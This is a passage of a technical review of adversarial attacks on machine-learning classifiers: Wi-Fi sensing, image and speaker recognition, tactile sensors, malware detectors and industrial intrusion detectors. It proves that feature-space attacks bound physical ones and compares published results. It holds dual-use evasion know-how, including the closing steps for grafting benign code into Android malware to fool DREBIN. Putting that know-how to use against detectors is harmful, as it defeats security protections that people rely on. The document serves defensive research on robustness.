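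Recent radio studies still sometimes leave out the attacker's channel. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026) attacked neural networks that recover data from 5G signals. Their simulated attacker sets a perturbation of 3,584 complex numbers directly at the receiver's two antennas, with perfect synchronisation. They point out that a real jammer's channel would restrict the perturbations it could produce and give the receiver something to measure and use against the jammer. They therefore present their results as evidence of a weakness in the receiver's model, not as an attack that someone could carry out with a real transmitter.

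Attacks that use radio hardware face more obstacles. *SATversary* (2025), a study of attacks on satellite fingerprinting, describes an earlier attempt to fool a fingerprinting system with software-defined radios at low sample rates as having had "limited success". Some physical attacks on radio don't try to deliver a finely calculated perturbation. Li and colleagues, for instance, attacked Wi-Fi sensing by altering the pilot symbols in a router's packets.

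### Cameras and loudspeakers

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had earlier studied the difference between digital and physical attacks in computer vision. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, they tested whether adversarial images would still fool a classifier after passing through a camera. They printed the images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, cropped the pictures out automatically and gave them to Inception v3, a standard image classifier. They chose not to control the angle, distance or lighting carefully.

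They compared three attacks. The "fast" attack takes a single gradient step, like the one in the radio experiment. The "basic iterative" attack takes many small steps. The "least-likely class" attack also takes many steps, but towards the label with the lowest predicted probability for the image. In the results below, the attacks could change each colour value by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, and each row comes from about 100 randomly chosen images.

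| Attack | Accuracy on the digital files | Accuracy on the photographs | Successful attacks undone by photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely-class attack was almost perfect on the digital files but the weakest of the three on the photographs, where the classifier scored 60.0%, not far below its 71.1% on photographs of the matching clean images. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps find subtle patterns that depend on exact pixel values, which printing and photographing destroy. The fast attack is cruder, and most of its effect survived.

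An attacker also cannot pick out the attacks that will survive being photographed by choosing those that worked best digitally. In another test, Kurakin and colleagues used only images on which the digital attack had produced a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence. Photographing these images undid 87.5% of the least-likely-class attacks, a larger share than among the randomly chosen images, but only 5.1% of the fast attacks.

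They applied one change at a time in software to find out which part of the process was responsible. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of attacks that used many steps. Blur and compression remove fine detail and leave the broad pattern, much as the smoothing step in Wi-Fi sensing does.

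None of the three attacks accounted for the camera. Kurakin and colleagues therefore treat the attacks' success rates as a lower bound on what an attacker who did account for it could achieve. Kim's attacker later accounted for the channel in much the same way.

More recent tests with sound show that the loss can depend heavily on the classifier. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) compares attacks on speaker recognition models before and after real playback through the air, averaged over nine combinations of devices. When the attacker designed the attack on the same model it was used against, playback lowered the success rate by 66.5 percentage points for a model called RawNet but did not lower it for another, ECAPA.

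The paper links RawNet's result to its front end, the first stage of processing. RawNet works from the sound wave itself, while ECAPA normally receives a summary of how much energy the sound has at each frequency. This may matter because an attack on the raw wave can exploit details too fine to survive a loudspeaker, whereas an attack on the summary has to change something coarser. If so, feature extraction can make an attack harder to design but also more likely to survive playback. The drop in success after playback was smaller, between 2.2 and 12.6 points, when the attacker designed the attack on one model and used it on another. Those figures are harder to interpret, because the success rate of an attack that seldom worked in digital form cannot fall far.

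### Attacks on the sensor's hardware

In all these cases the sensor does its normal job, and the attacker gives it something misleading to measure. A physical attacker can also exploit the sensor's own flaws. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, review attacks of this kind, which make a sensor respond to signals that its designers never meant it to pick up. They divide the weaknesses into two groups:

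- An *out-of-range* signal is of the right kind but too strong or at the wrong frequency. Very bright light can saturate a camera, and some microphones convert ultrasound into what looks like audible speech.
- A *cross-field* signal is of the wrong kind altogether. A flickering laser can make a microphone register sound, and radio interference can create a voltage in a sensor's wiring.

Sampling can make an out-of-range signal look like a genuine one. A sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second cannot distinguish a vibration of 990 cycles a second from one of 10, because both produce the same readings. If the filter in front of the converter does not remove the faster vibration, the system records a slow movement that never happened. Software that later cleans the readings has no direct way to tell this false movement from a real one.

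How much an attacker has to know about a sensor depends on the flaw they exploit. They can saturate a camera without knowing the details of that camera model, since all cameras saturate. For attacks that use resonance or electromagnetic interference, they need to know which frequencies the sensor responds to, and they usually find these by testing an identical device. Distance also limits attacks. In the studies that Xiao and colleagues reviewed, lasers affected microphones from as far as 25 metres away, while many attacks with radiated interference worked only within about 10 centimetres.

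Precise control is harder than disruption. A neural network's answer often stays the same despite considerable noise or partial corruption in a reading. To get a chosen answer, attackers typically search for the attack signal settings that mislead the network most. They may have only a few settings to adjust, such as strength, timing and duration, whereas a feature attacker in the Wi-Fi example can adjust 85,500 numbers.

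In *GhostTac*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) achieved such control over tactile sensors, the pressure-sensitive pads on robot hands. Without touching the robot, they used electromagnetic interference to alter the readings of all 15 sensors they tried, from eight manufacturers. One experiment targeted a classifier that identifies a material from how pressure changes as the pad slides across it. They first worked out in software which false readings would mislead the classifier, then produced them with real interference, changing its answer for all four materials.

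The false readings could be large and unrealistic. One pad with 36 sensing cells registered an average of 4.8 kg per cell, about 173 kg in total, which Wang and colleagues note is physically impossible in normal use. They had much less control over position because the interference spread across neighbouring wires. They could steer it along one direction of the grid but could not reliably confine it to a chosen cell.

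## Why does control of the features set an upper bound?

When a feature attacker has every option that a physical attacker has, plus some others, the best feature attack does at least as much damage as the best physical one, because adding options cannot lower the maximum damage an attacker can do.

### The proof

Suppose a recording has clean features x and true label y. Let P(x) be the set of feature vectors that the physical attacker can produce from it, and F(x) the set that the feature attacker can produce. In the Wi-Fi example, F(x) is the ball of radius ε around x, and P(x) contains every feature vector that can result when Eve's signal passes through the room, the receiver and the extraction step. The loss when the classifier f is given x′ is ℓ(f(x′), y).

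1. By containment, every point in P(x) also lies in F(x).
2. Let p be the point in P(x) with the highest loss. By step 1, p lies in F(x) as well.
3. The maximum loss over F(x) is at least the loss at any point in F(x), and p is one of those points. Therefore

   max of ℓ over P(x) ≤ max of ℓ over F(x)

4. This holds for each recording separately, so it also holds for the average over any set of recordings, as long as both attackers face the same ones.

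If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the right one, the average in step 4 is the worst-case error, so the physical attacker's worst-case error is no higher than the feature attacker's. The argument also works for other losses. To train a classifier to resist attacks, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes search for the perturbation of each recording that maximizes the loss, then adjust the model to reduce the average of those maximum losses.

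In optimisation, this is called relaxation. When a maximisation problem is too hard to solve, dropping some of its constraints gives an easier problem whose maximum is an upper bound for the original. The bound is exact if the best point in the easier problem also satisfies the dropped constraints. For Wi-Fi sensing, that would mean Eve could transmit a signal that produces the worst feature vector in the ball.

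The features after a radio attack also depend on noise, which Eve does not control. For any outcome of the noise, containment places the attacked features inside the ball around the features that the same noise would have produced without her. The loss under her attack is therefore at most the maximum over that ball for every outcome, so the bound also holds on average. It holds whether she has never seen the classifier or has all its parameters, because P(x) includes everything she could cause, by calculation or by luck.

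### What the proof assumes

The proof has four premises: containment, the same fixed classifier, the same loss, and a true maximum.

Containment is the hardest condition to establish. Wi-Fi researchers usually choose ε in decibels, but that choice doesn't guarantee that the ε-ball contains every point a real transmitter can reach. If Eve can reach a point outside the ball that the classifier gets wrong, she may do more damage than the supposed upper bound.

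Gopalakrishnan and Hailes do argue for containment in one case. Some attacks, such as tampering with the pilot symbols, multiply the signal by a factor α instead of adding something to it. Multiplying x by α gives the same result as adding δ = (α − 1)x, so they describe the additive model as a superset of the multiplicative one. This holds only if the budget is large enough to allow δ, which has length |α − 1| · ‖x‖. A 20 dB budget, which is 10% of ‖x‖, covers only factors between 0.9 and 1.1. An attack that halves the values needs a budget of at least 50% of ‖x‖, or about 6 dB.

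Both maxima also have to be computed for the same classifier, with the same parameters. If an engineer computes the bound and then compresses the model to fit a small device, the bound is for the original model, not the one running on the device.

The bound also holds only for the loss used to measure it. Suppose a feature attacker can make a gait recognition system identify an intruder as the householder in only 5% of recordings. That figure limits how often an intruder can impersonate the householder, but not how often an intruder can be misidentified as anyone at all.

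Finally, the right-hand side of the inequality has to be a true maximum, but an attack algorithm returns only the worst point it found. In one of Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's identification tests, adding physical constraints while keeping the same perturbation budgets raised the average attack success rate from 2.2% to 5.4%. Restricting the attacker's options cannot raise the true worst case, so the unconstrained search must have missed some successful attacks.

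### An example with three points

Suppose a classifier computes the score 3a − 4b from two features, a and b. A positive score gives the right label for all three recordings below. Both attackers may perturb the features by a vector of length at most 1.

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) prove in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* that, for a classifier that adds up weighted features, a perturbation of length ε can change the score by at most ε times the length of the weight vector. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that if you multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the products, the total cannot exceed the product of the vectors' lengths. Here the weights are 3 and −4, so the weight vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and a perturbation of length 1 can lower the score by at most 5. The attacker's best move is to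 subtract 0.6 from a and add 0.8 to b, which lowers the score by exactly 5.

The physical attacker can only move a and b together, by the same amount t. The attack on tactile sensors was similarly limited, since interference aimed at one cell spread to its neighbours. The perturbation (t, t) has length √2 · |t|, so |t| can be at most 0.71. The effects of the two shifts on the score mostly cancel, changing it by 3t − 4t = −t, so the attacker can lower it by at most 0.71.

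| Clean features (a, b) | Clean score | Lowest score under the feature attacker | Lowest score under the physical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1.5) | 6 | 1 | 5.29 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | −3 | 1.29 |
| (1, 0.65) | 0.4 | −4.6 | −0.31 |

The feature attacker flips two of the three labels and the physical attacker flips one, so the bound is 67% and the actual damage is 33%. The point (4, 1.5) is safe from both. A defender who knew that the physical attacker stays within the budget, but not that a and b have to move together, could have concluded from the feature attack alone that this point is safe from the physical attacker.

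The gap depends heavily on the budget. The smallest length at which the feature attacker can bring a point's score to zero is the clean score divided by 5, which is 1.2, 0.4 and 0.08 for the three points. Steunou and colleagues call this length the certified radius. The physical attacker needs √2 times the clean score, or 8.49, 2.83 and 0.57.

| Budget | Bound from the feature attacker | Damage by the physical attacker |
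|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 100% | 33% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The real damage never exceeds the bound, but the difference between them ranges from 0 to 67 percentage points. So even for one classifier and one physical attacker, applying a fixed correction to the bound does not give an estimate of the real damage.

### Choosing a budget that is large enough

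A defender can sometimes calculate a budget for a raw-input attacker that guarantees containment. The calculation needs a limit on how much feature extraction can amplify a change to the input. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, uses such a limit for two-stage image classifiers. The first stage turns a photograph of a bird into readable concepts, such as "has curved beak", and the second picks a species from those concepts. Sridhar assumes that the first stage is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, which means that its outputs for two images are never more than L times as far apart as the images. An attacker therefore has to change the image by at least d/L to move the concepts by a distance d.

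The same inequality implies that an attacker who changes the input by at most r moves the output by at most L · r. A ball of radius ε = L · r around the original output therefore contains every output this attacker can reach.

The Wi-Fi extraction steps are simple enough to try this. Taking the amplitude of a channel estimate cannot stretch a change, because the magnitudes of two complex numbers differ by no more than the numbers do, and a plain moving average over time cannot stretch it either. Normalisation can stretch a change, most of all on the steadiest subcarrier. If that subcarrier has a standard deviation of 0.05, L is 1/0.05 = 20. The defender would then need an ε of 40 against an attacker who can change the stored channel estimates by a total length of 2. This is more than the 29 that a 20 dB budget allowed in the earlier estimate. The resulting bound would be valid but probably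 loose, since only a change concentrated on the steadiest subcarrier could move the features by close to 40.

This method does not extend directly to an attacker with a transmitter. Automatic gain control can make the readings jump, and no finite L covers a jump. The defender would have to bound the size of the jumps in some other way, for example from the receiver's specifications.

### Deriving the feature attacker from the real one

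The arguments so far start from the feature attacker's set, and the defender then has to check that the real attacker stays inside it. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues start from the real attacker instead in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Their main example is Android malware, but they also apply their framework to images, text and PDF files.

They begin with a real object z, such as a program, with features x = φ(z), and call φ the feature mapping. The attacker applies a sequence of transformations T to the object, and the classifier then reads φ(T(z)). Their attacks are targeted. The transformations have to satisfy the problem-space constraints, written Γ, which come in four kinds:

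- *Available transformations* are the changes that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code to a program without removing any.
- *Preserved semantics* means that the object still does its job. For a program, the attacker can check this with a set of tests that should give the same output before and after the change.
- *Plausibility* means that a person who inspects the object would take it for a genuine one.
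- *Robustness to preprocessing* means that the change survives any cleaning that happens before classification, such as image compression or the removal of code that never runs.

These rules limit how the features can change. If the attacker can only add code, for example, a feature that records whether a program uses some function can change from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0. Pierazzi and colleagues call these limits the feature-space constraints, written Ω, and say that Γ determines Ω. Some rules in Γ have no counterpart in Ω, because the features might not show, for instance, whether a program has grown suspiciously large.

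They write the relationship loosely as Ω ⊆ Γ, where Ω and Γ are lists of rules. The shorter list rules out fewer perturbations, so Ω ⊆ Γ corresponds to P(x) ⊆ F(x). The first expression can look backwards because the feature attacker has the shorter list of rules but the larger set of perturbations.

The framework of Pierazzi and colleagues guarantees containment because every rule in Ω follows from Γ, so any perturbation that a valid transformation can cause satisfies Ω. A Wi-Fi study that sets a budget of 20 dB lacks this guarantee, since the budget did not come from an analysis of what a transmitter can do. Pierazzi and colleagues also consider a limit on the size of the perturbation less relevant to attacks on real objects such as programs. A malware author needs the altered program to work and cares little how much its features change.

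#### Side-effect features

An attacker who has worked out the ideal perturbation δ\* usually can't produce exactly that. Suppose δ\* requires a program to use one more system function. The attacker has to add the call, give it valid parameters and import the code it depends on, and each addition may switch on other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features and write them as η, so the classifier reads

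φ(T(z)) = x + δ\* + η

The side effects do not follow the gradient, so they can help or hurt the attack. The attacker generally cannot calculate them in advance. Pierazzi and colleagues compare them to a projection, which moves a point that breaks the rules to one that satisfies them.

In the two-feature classifier, projecting the feature attack gives a much weaker attack than the physical attacker could achieve. The feature attacker's best perturbation δ\* was (−0.6, 0.8). The nearest perturbation that changes a and b equally is (0.1, 0.1), so the side effect is η = (0.7, −0.7). The projected perturbation lowers the score by only 0.1, but the physical attacker could lower it by 0.71 by ignoring δ\* and looking for the best equal change. At (1, 0.65), where the clean score is 0.4, the projected attack fails and the better one succeeds. Failing to convert a feature attack into a real one therefore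 doesn't show that the example is safe.

Pierazzi and colleagues also state the inequality between the maxima in terms of confidence, meaning how far the chosen label's score exceeds the highest score among the other labels. If the feature attacker uses the perturbation with the highest possible confidence under Ω, no real attack can have higher confidence. The claim holds only for this maximum. If the feature attacker stops as soon as the label flips, a real attack may have higher confidence because its side effects may push the example further into the wrong class.

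#### When a feature attack is necessary, and when it is enough

Pierazzi and colleagues' first theorem says that a successful feature-space attack under Ω is a necessary condition for a successful attack on the real object. They prove it by contradiction:

1. Assume that no perturbation allowed by Ω succeeds, but that some valid sequence of transformations does.
2. Each transformation in the sequence shifts the features by some amount. Adding up the shifts gives a total perturbation, δ†.
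3. The sequence satisfies Γ, and Γ is at least as strict as Ω, so δ† satisfies Ω too.
4. The sequence fools the classifier, so δ† is a successful perturbation allowed by Ω. This contradicts the assumption.

This is the same inclusion argument, applied to a single object and a yes-or-no outcome. Step 3 uses containment, and the theorem would fail without it.

The second theorem shows that a feature-space attack is sufficient for a real attack to exist if the attacker can also turn every perturbation allowed by Ω into a valid change to the real object. The proof assumes that the attacker knows, for each feature, a transformation that changes it by any desired amount without changing the others. The attacker then applies the matching transformation for each nonzero entry of δ\*, one at a time, until the features equal x + δ\*.

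This condition means that F(x) lies inside P(x). Together with containment, it makes the two sets equal, so the bound is exact. Pierazzi and colleagues give the example of digital images, where an attacker who edits the file can set each pixel independently. They add that an attacker with this freedom over only some of the features can restrict the search to those. The attacker who hacked the ankle sensor had this kind of partial control.

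An attack can succeed without meeting the sufficient condition, because it needs only one achievable perturbation that fools the classifier. In the two-feature example, the physical attacker fails the condition because it cannot change a on its own, yet it still flips the label at (1, 0.65). Pierazzi and colleagues require every perturbation to be achievable because an attacker may not know which real change would produce a particular δ\*.

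### Why the inference runs one way

Given containment, proving that no feature attack works on an example also proves that no physical attack works on it. But an example can resist every physical attack and still be vulnerable to a feature attack. At (2, 1), the feature attacker succeeds by lowering a and raising b, which can push the score down to −3. This physical attacker cannot make those changes and cannot get the score below 1.29.

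In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) studied a malware classifier from a commercial antivirus product. The product runs a suspicious program in an isolated environment and records its behaviour in a report, which the classifier reads. An attacker can alter the program but cannot edit the report at will. Every working program maps to a point in the feature space, but many points correspond to no working program. Gradient methods can move anywhere in the space, so they often end at one of these unreachable points.

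Classifiers that read tables of data raise the same problem. *CaFA* (2025) attributes many unrealisable feature attacks on these classifiers to broken data-integrity rules. Suppose a network record lists 10 packets, 1,000 bytes in total and an average of 100 bytes per packet. A feature attacker can change the average to 150 and leave the other two numbers alone. No traffic could produce that record, because the average must equal the total bytes divided by the number of packets.

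How well a successful feature attack predicts real danger depends on who controls the features. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) compares phishing detection with network intrusion detection. In phishing detection, many features describe the structure of a web address, which the attacker writes, so changing them freely is fairly realistic. In network intrusion detection, the protocol fixes some features and others depend on the rest, so many such changes are impossible. Limiting the attack to a few features does not solve this problem, because even a small change can violate one of these constraints.

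Defenders can also use this inference to catch mistakes. If a real attack fools the classifier on an example, some point in F(x) must fool it too. So if a transmission in a real room succeeds on a recording that defenders had judged safe from the feature analysis, at least one of the four premises is false.

### A guarantee without a small budget

The feature attacker's set does not have to be a ball. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) applies the one-way inference to attackers who may change a program as much as they like, but only in certain directions.

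Many tools can add material to a Windows program, but removing material without breaking the program is harder. Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 features that an ordinary attacker can raise but not easily lower, such as the number of sections in the file and the number of functions it imports. Whatever this attacker does to a program with feature vector x, every entry of the new vector is at least as high as the same entry of x. F(x) is the set of all vectors that meet this condition, and it has no upper limit.

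These features go into a monotonic classifier, whose score for "malicious" never falls when a feature rises. Suppose the classifier adds the number of sections to a tenth of the number of imported functions, and flags any program that scores 8 or more. Malware with 5 sections and 40 imports scores 9. Adding 100 empty sections raises the score to 109, and no other addition can bring the score below 9. Since the classifier detects every point in F(x), it also detects every program an attacker can actually produce through such additions. An attacker might still make a harmless program look malicious, which the guarantee does not cover.

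The approach loses some accuracy because a monotonic detector cannot treat the presence of any feature as a sign that a program is harmless. Gimenez and colleagues note that an earlier monotonic detector lost significant detection performance.

The guarantee also depends on the features being ones that can only rise. A count of readable strings meets this condition if the attacker can't remove strings. But the share of those strings' characters that are the letter "e" can fall, because the attacker can add text without that letter. Containment can also fail when the attacker gains new abilities. Removing an imported function usually requires the malware's source code, which someone who rents the malware may not have. An attacker with the code can lower the import count and reach points outside F(x).

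## How much less damage do realistic attacks do?

The gap between the bound and the damage a realistic attacker can do varies widely between systems. In Wi-Fi activity recognition, making attacks follow rules that imitate a radio channel cut their average success by half to three quarters. On data from a water treatment testbed, an attacker who obeyed rules learned from the plant's normal readings still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The Wi-Fi comparison is more direct, because Gopalakrishnan and Hailes attacked the same classifiers with the same budgets, both with and without the channel rules.

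### A feature attack that imitates a radio channel

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested their five classifier designs on four datasets. Two come from the NTU-Fi laboratory recordings, one for recognising activities and one for identifying people. The other two cover the same tasks and come from CSI-Bench, a larger collection recorded in homes and offices with commercial devices such as smart speakers and plugs. The budgets ran from 40 dB to 5 dB, or 1% to 56% of the features' length.

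The experiments used three kinds of attack. In the white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier and calculates a new perturbation for each recording. In the transfer attack, the attacker calculates the perturbation on one classifier and tries it on a different design trained on the same data. The universal attack uses a single perturbation for every recording, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance how the person will move.

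In the constrained version, the attack algorithm repeatedly passes δ through four steps as it searches:

1. *Correlation across frequencies.* A change in the room affects neighbouring subcarriers in similar ways. The algorithm therefore replaces each entry of δ with a weighted sum over all the subcarriers, in which the nearest ones count most.
2. *Smoothing in time.* A channel changes gradually as people move. The algorithm averages each entry with those just before and after it, using bell-shaped weights.
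3. *Correlation across antennas.* Antennas on one receiver pick up many of the same reflections. The algorithm estimates from the clean recording how the antennas' readings vary together, as a covariance matrix R. It then factors R into LLᴴ, where ᴴ marks the conjugate transpose, and multiplies the antennas' perturbations by L. A change to one antenna now comes with related changes to the others.
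4. *Rescaling to the budget.* If δ is now longer than ε, the algorithm shrinks it to length ε. If it is shorter, the algorithm leaves it alone.

The white-box and transfer attacks also include a small penalty for perturbed recordings that differ statistically from clean ones.

In one version of step 1, the weight between subcarriers at frequencies fᵢ and fⱼ is

exp(−(2πτ|fᵢ − fⱼ|)²)

where τ is the delay spread, a measure of how far apart in time the copies of a wave arrive. Suppose τ is 50 nanoseconds and the subcarriers are 312.5 kHz apart, a common spacing in Wi-Fi. The weight is then 0.99 for adjacent subcarriers, 0.38 for subcarriers ten places apart and 0.02 for those twenty places apart. An attacker can still change a broad group of subcarriers but can no longer change one and spare its neighbours.

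Step 2 has a similar effect on timing. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, it removes a perturbation that alternates between +1 and −1 at successive time steps but leaves a constant perturbation of +1 unchanged. This mostly limits the attacker to slow patterns, so the rules reduce the damage most when the classifier is vulnerable mainly to fast ones.

Because of step 4, every constrained perturbation also lies in the ball that the unrestricted attacker can search. The constrained attacker therefore can't do more damage than the unrestricted attacker's worst case.

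### Results for activity recognition

The rules reduced the average success of all three attacks on activity recognition. The white-box and transfer figures below are averages over all four budgets, but the universal attack used only the 10 dB budget, so the rows are not comparable.

| Attack | NTU-Fi, budget only | NTU-Fi, with the rules | CSI-Bench, budget only | CSI-Bench, with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
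| White-box | 53.5% | 27.1% | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Transfer | 8.8% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 5.0% |
| Universal | 59.1% | 30.3% | 72.3% | 20.5% |

White-box success fell by about half on NTU-Fi and by about three quarters on CSI-Bench. The universal attack's success fell by nearly the same proportions. In the identification tests, where attacks rarely worked even without the rules, the rules had no consistent effect.

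Success rates varied widely around these averages. For the white-box attack on NTU-Fi, the standard deviation was 44.6 percentage points without the rules and 28.3 with them. On CSI-Bench, it was 35.3 and 22.8. This spread mostly reflects differences between tests rather than uncertainty in measuring any one of them, since each average pools five classifiers and four budgets. Across attacks with and without the rules, mean white-box success on NTU-Fi was 3.0% at 40 dB and 64.8% at 5 dB.

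Results differed just as much between classifiers. On the same recordings, mean success was 60.6% against TimeSformer but 4.2% against the multilayer perceptron, the simplest of the five designs. Since 4.2% is the average of the constrained and unconstrained results, the rules can have lowered average success against the perceptron by at most about 8 points, because even unconstrained attacks rarely succeeded. A defender who halved every unrestricted success rate, based on the overall result for NTU-Fi, would be wrong about most individual classifiers.

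Gopalakrishnan and Hailes give two examples of single classifiers, with the time the attacker needed to compute each perturbation:

| Classifier and data | Success, budget only | Success, with the rules | Time, budget only | Time, with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM on CSI-Bench | 98.4% | 30.3% | 11.5 ms | 47.3 ms |
| LeNet on NTU-Fi | 96.9% | 51.2% | 103.9 ms | 279.3 ms |

BiLSTM is a network that reads the time steps both forwards and backwards, and LeNet is a small image-style network. The rules made the attack on BiLSTM take four times as long, which Gopalakrishnan and Hailes count as a second obstacle for the attacker. This obstacle looks minor, because the slower attack still takes less than a twentieth of a second per recording, and an attacker who uses a universal perturbation can compute it once, in advance.

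The CSI-Bench recordings have only one antenna channel, so step 3 had no other channels to correlate and could only scale δ. The larger of the two reductions therefore came from the limits on frequency and time, together with the statistical penalty. That fits the perturbation maps from the NTU-Fi tests, where the unrestricted attack concentrated on particular subcarriers and moments.

### Why these are not over-the-air results

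The constrained attacker in these tests still changes the classifier's input directly instead of transmitting a signal. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe the rules that limit these changes as a proxy for the channel and the receiver. This proxy can overstate or understate the damage a transmitted attack would do.

Step 1 can forbid changes that a transmitter could cause. The physical argument for this step concerns the channel, but the algorithm applies it to normalised features. Suppose a real signal raises the amplitude of two neighbouring subcarriers by 0.1 each. If their standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.5, the normalised features rise by 2 and 0.2. The physical change is smooth across frequency, but the change in the features is not, so step 1 would flatten it.

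The proxy can also allow smooth perturbations that no transmitter could cause. The white-box attacker still sees the whole recording before choosing the first entry of δ, and no rule accounts for the attacker's position, power or channel, or for the receiver's gain control.

So the best real attack's success rate could be higher or lower than 27.1% on NTU-Fi and 19.3% on CSI-Bench. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that unrestricted attacks "drastically overestimate real-world vulnerability". Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that much of the damage from unrestricted attacks depended on patterns too sharp to survive this particular filter. If real channels filter out the same patterns, unrestricted attacks do overestimate real-world vulnerability, but someone has to test that with a transmitter.

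### Counting impossible inputs

We can also judge how realistic a feature attack is by running it without rules and counting how many of the results could never occur. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) does this for intrusion detectors on industrial networks. The detectors divide traffic into two-second windows and compute five features for each connection in each window: packet count, total bytes, duration, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between packets.

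These features are related by arithmetic, like the average packet size and the totals in the earlier network record. For example, five packets with an average gap of 0.4 seconds must span 1.6 seconds, but a feature attacker can change one number without changing the other.

Ennaji and colleagues compared two attacks on the features with one on the traffic. The feature attacks were random noise and a search that repeatedly queried the detector. In the traffic attack, the attacker sent some packets slightly earlier or later so that they fell on the other side of a window boundary. The attacker didn't change the packets' contents or query the detector.

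The feature attacks produced physically inconsistent records in roughly 44% to 67% of windows. On the ToN-IoT dataset, the timing attack produced them in 2.6% to 15.1% of windows for backdoor traffic and 7.5% to 47.7% for ransomware. On the second dataset, DataSense, the gap was smaller, and for several kinds of traffic the timing attack produced about as many inconsistent records as the feature attacks, or more.

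The DataSense result may reflect a flaw in the check. After moving the packets, the researchers recomputed all five features from the new times. Any list of packet times describes traffic that someone could send, so the recomputed records should be possible. Ennaji and colleagues suggest that windows with few packets create arithmetic edge cases, which would mean that the check flags some records that could occur. The 44% to 67% for the feature attacks may include false alarms of the same kind.

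The feature search also caused more damage. With shifts of up to a second, the timing attack hid 17% to 23% of the backdoor windows that the detectors had previously caught, depending on the classifier. The search had a substantially higher rate when tested on one of those classifiers, a random forest, but needed 29,120 queries. Ennaji and colleagues expected the higher rate because the search could use combinations of features that real traffic cannot have.

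#### An attacker can look for inputs that obey the rules

Even a perfect check of whether an attack's results are possible would not measure how much less damage realistic attacks do. If 60% of the results are impossible, the attacker may still be able to find a possible one for each of those examples by searching differently. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) tested how much difference such a search makes.

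Two of their five datasets come from water testbeds, which are scaled-down plants built for research. SWaT, which treats water, has 51 sensors and actuators, and WADI, which distributes it, has 123. For each testbed, a neural network classifies a set of readings as normal or anomalous. When the plant works normally, its readings satisfy relationships called physical invariants. For example, the level in a tank should rise when a pump fills it. A defender can check these invariants separately from the classifier, so an altered reading that violates one may reveal the attack.

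Writing down every invariant of a complex plant is difficult, so Nishad and colleagues learned rules from the data. They looked for a weighted sum of the readings, x·c, that stays close to zero during normal operation. On the SWaT test data, this sum averaged 0.0098 for normal readings and 0.1687 for anomalous ones. An altered reading satisfies the rule if its sum is at most one standard deviation above the normal average.

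They then compared projected gradient descent, a standard attack that ignores the rules, with their own algorithm, which searches for an altered input that both gets a wrong label and obeys the rules. Both attacks had a budget of 0.4, which for SWaT is about 9% of the average length of a reading, close to the 20 dB budget in the Wi-Fi tests. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier got the label wrong and the altered input obeyed every rule.

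| Data | Attack that ignores the rules | Attack that searches within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Water treatment (SWaT) | 32.8% | 91.2% |
| Water distribution (WADI) | 1.0% | 25.6% |
| Traffic from medical devices | 12.6% | 97.8% |
| Network intrusion records | 2.2% | 83.8% |
| Loan applications | 0.0% | 45.2% |

The rules protect most of the five systems much less than someone would conclude from running only the standard attack. When that attack's invalid results are discarded, all five systems appear fairly well protected.

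Nishad and colleagues counted the standard attack as a failure when it fooled the classifier but broke a rule, so the middle column doesn't show how much damage an unrestricted feature attacker could do. The table still gives an upper bound on how much the rules reduced the worst case. No attacker can succeed on more than 100% of examples, so at this budget the reduction was at most 8.8 percentage points on SWaT and 2.2 points on the medical devices.

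The ceiling for WADI is about 74 points, which leaves the question open. The rules may protect the system, the classifier may be hard to fool within this budget even without them, or the search may have missed successful attacks. More searching helped in some cases. With about twice as many steps, the success rate on WADI rose to 28.8%. On the loan applications, a slower evolutionary algorithm with a large search budget reached a success rate of 69.4%.

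The learned rules also capture only part of a plant's physics. They check one set of readings at a time, so they cannot detect a tank that empties faster than its outlet pipe allows. The 91.2% shows that these rules offer little protection, but more complete checks might stop some of the same attacks.

### Real programs that evaded detection at scale

The attacks described so far altered recorded data. In the Android experiment in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi and colleagues altered the programs themselves, under the four kinds of constraint in their theory. If realistic constraints always removed most of the danger, this attack should have had little success.

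The main target was DREBIN, a malware detector that examines an app without running it. DREBIN checks the app for a long list of components, such as permissions, web addresses and pieces of text. It gives each component a weight and adds up the weights of those present to get a score. Some components count as evidence of malware and others as evidence that the app is harmless, so an attacker can lower the score by adding more of the harmless kind.

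Adding a component to a list of features takes one keystroke, but adding it to a working program takes several steps:

1. Choose a component that would make the malware look more harmless, and find a genuine app that contains it.
2. Find the place in the genuine app's code that uses the component.
3. Copy that code, along with every function it calls.
4. Trace backwards to find the statements that prepare its inputs, and copy those too.
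5. Insert all of this into the malware.

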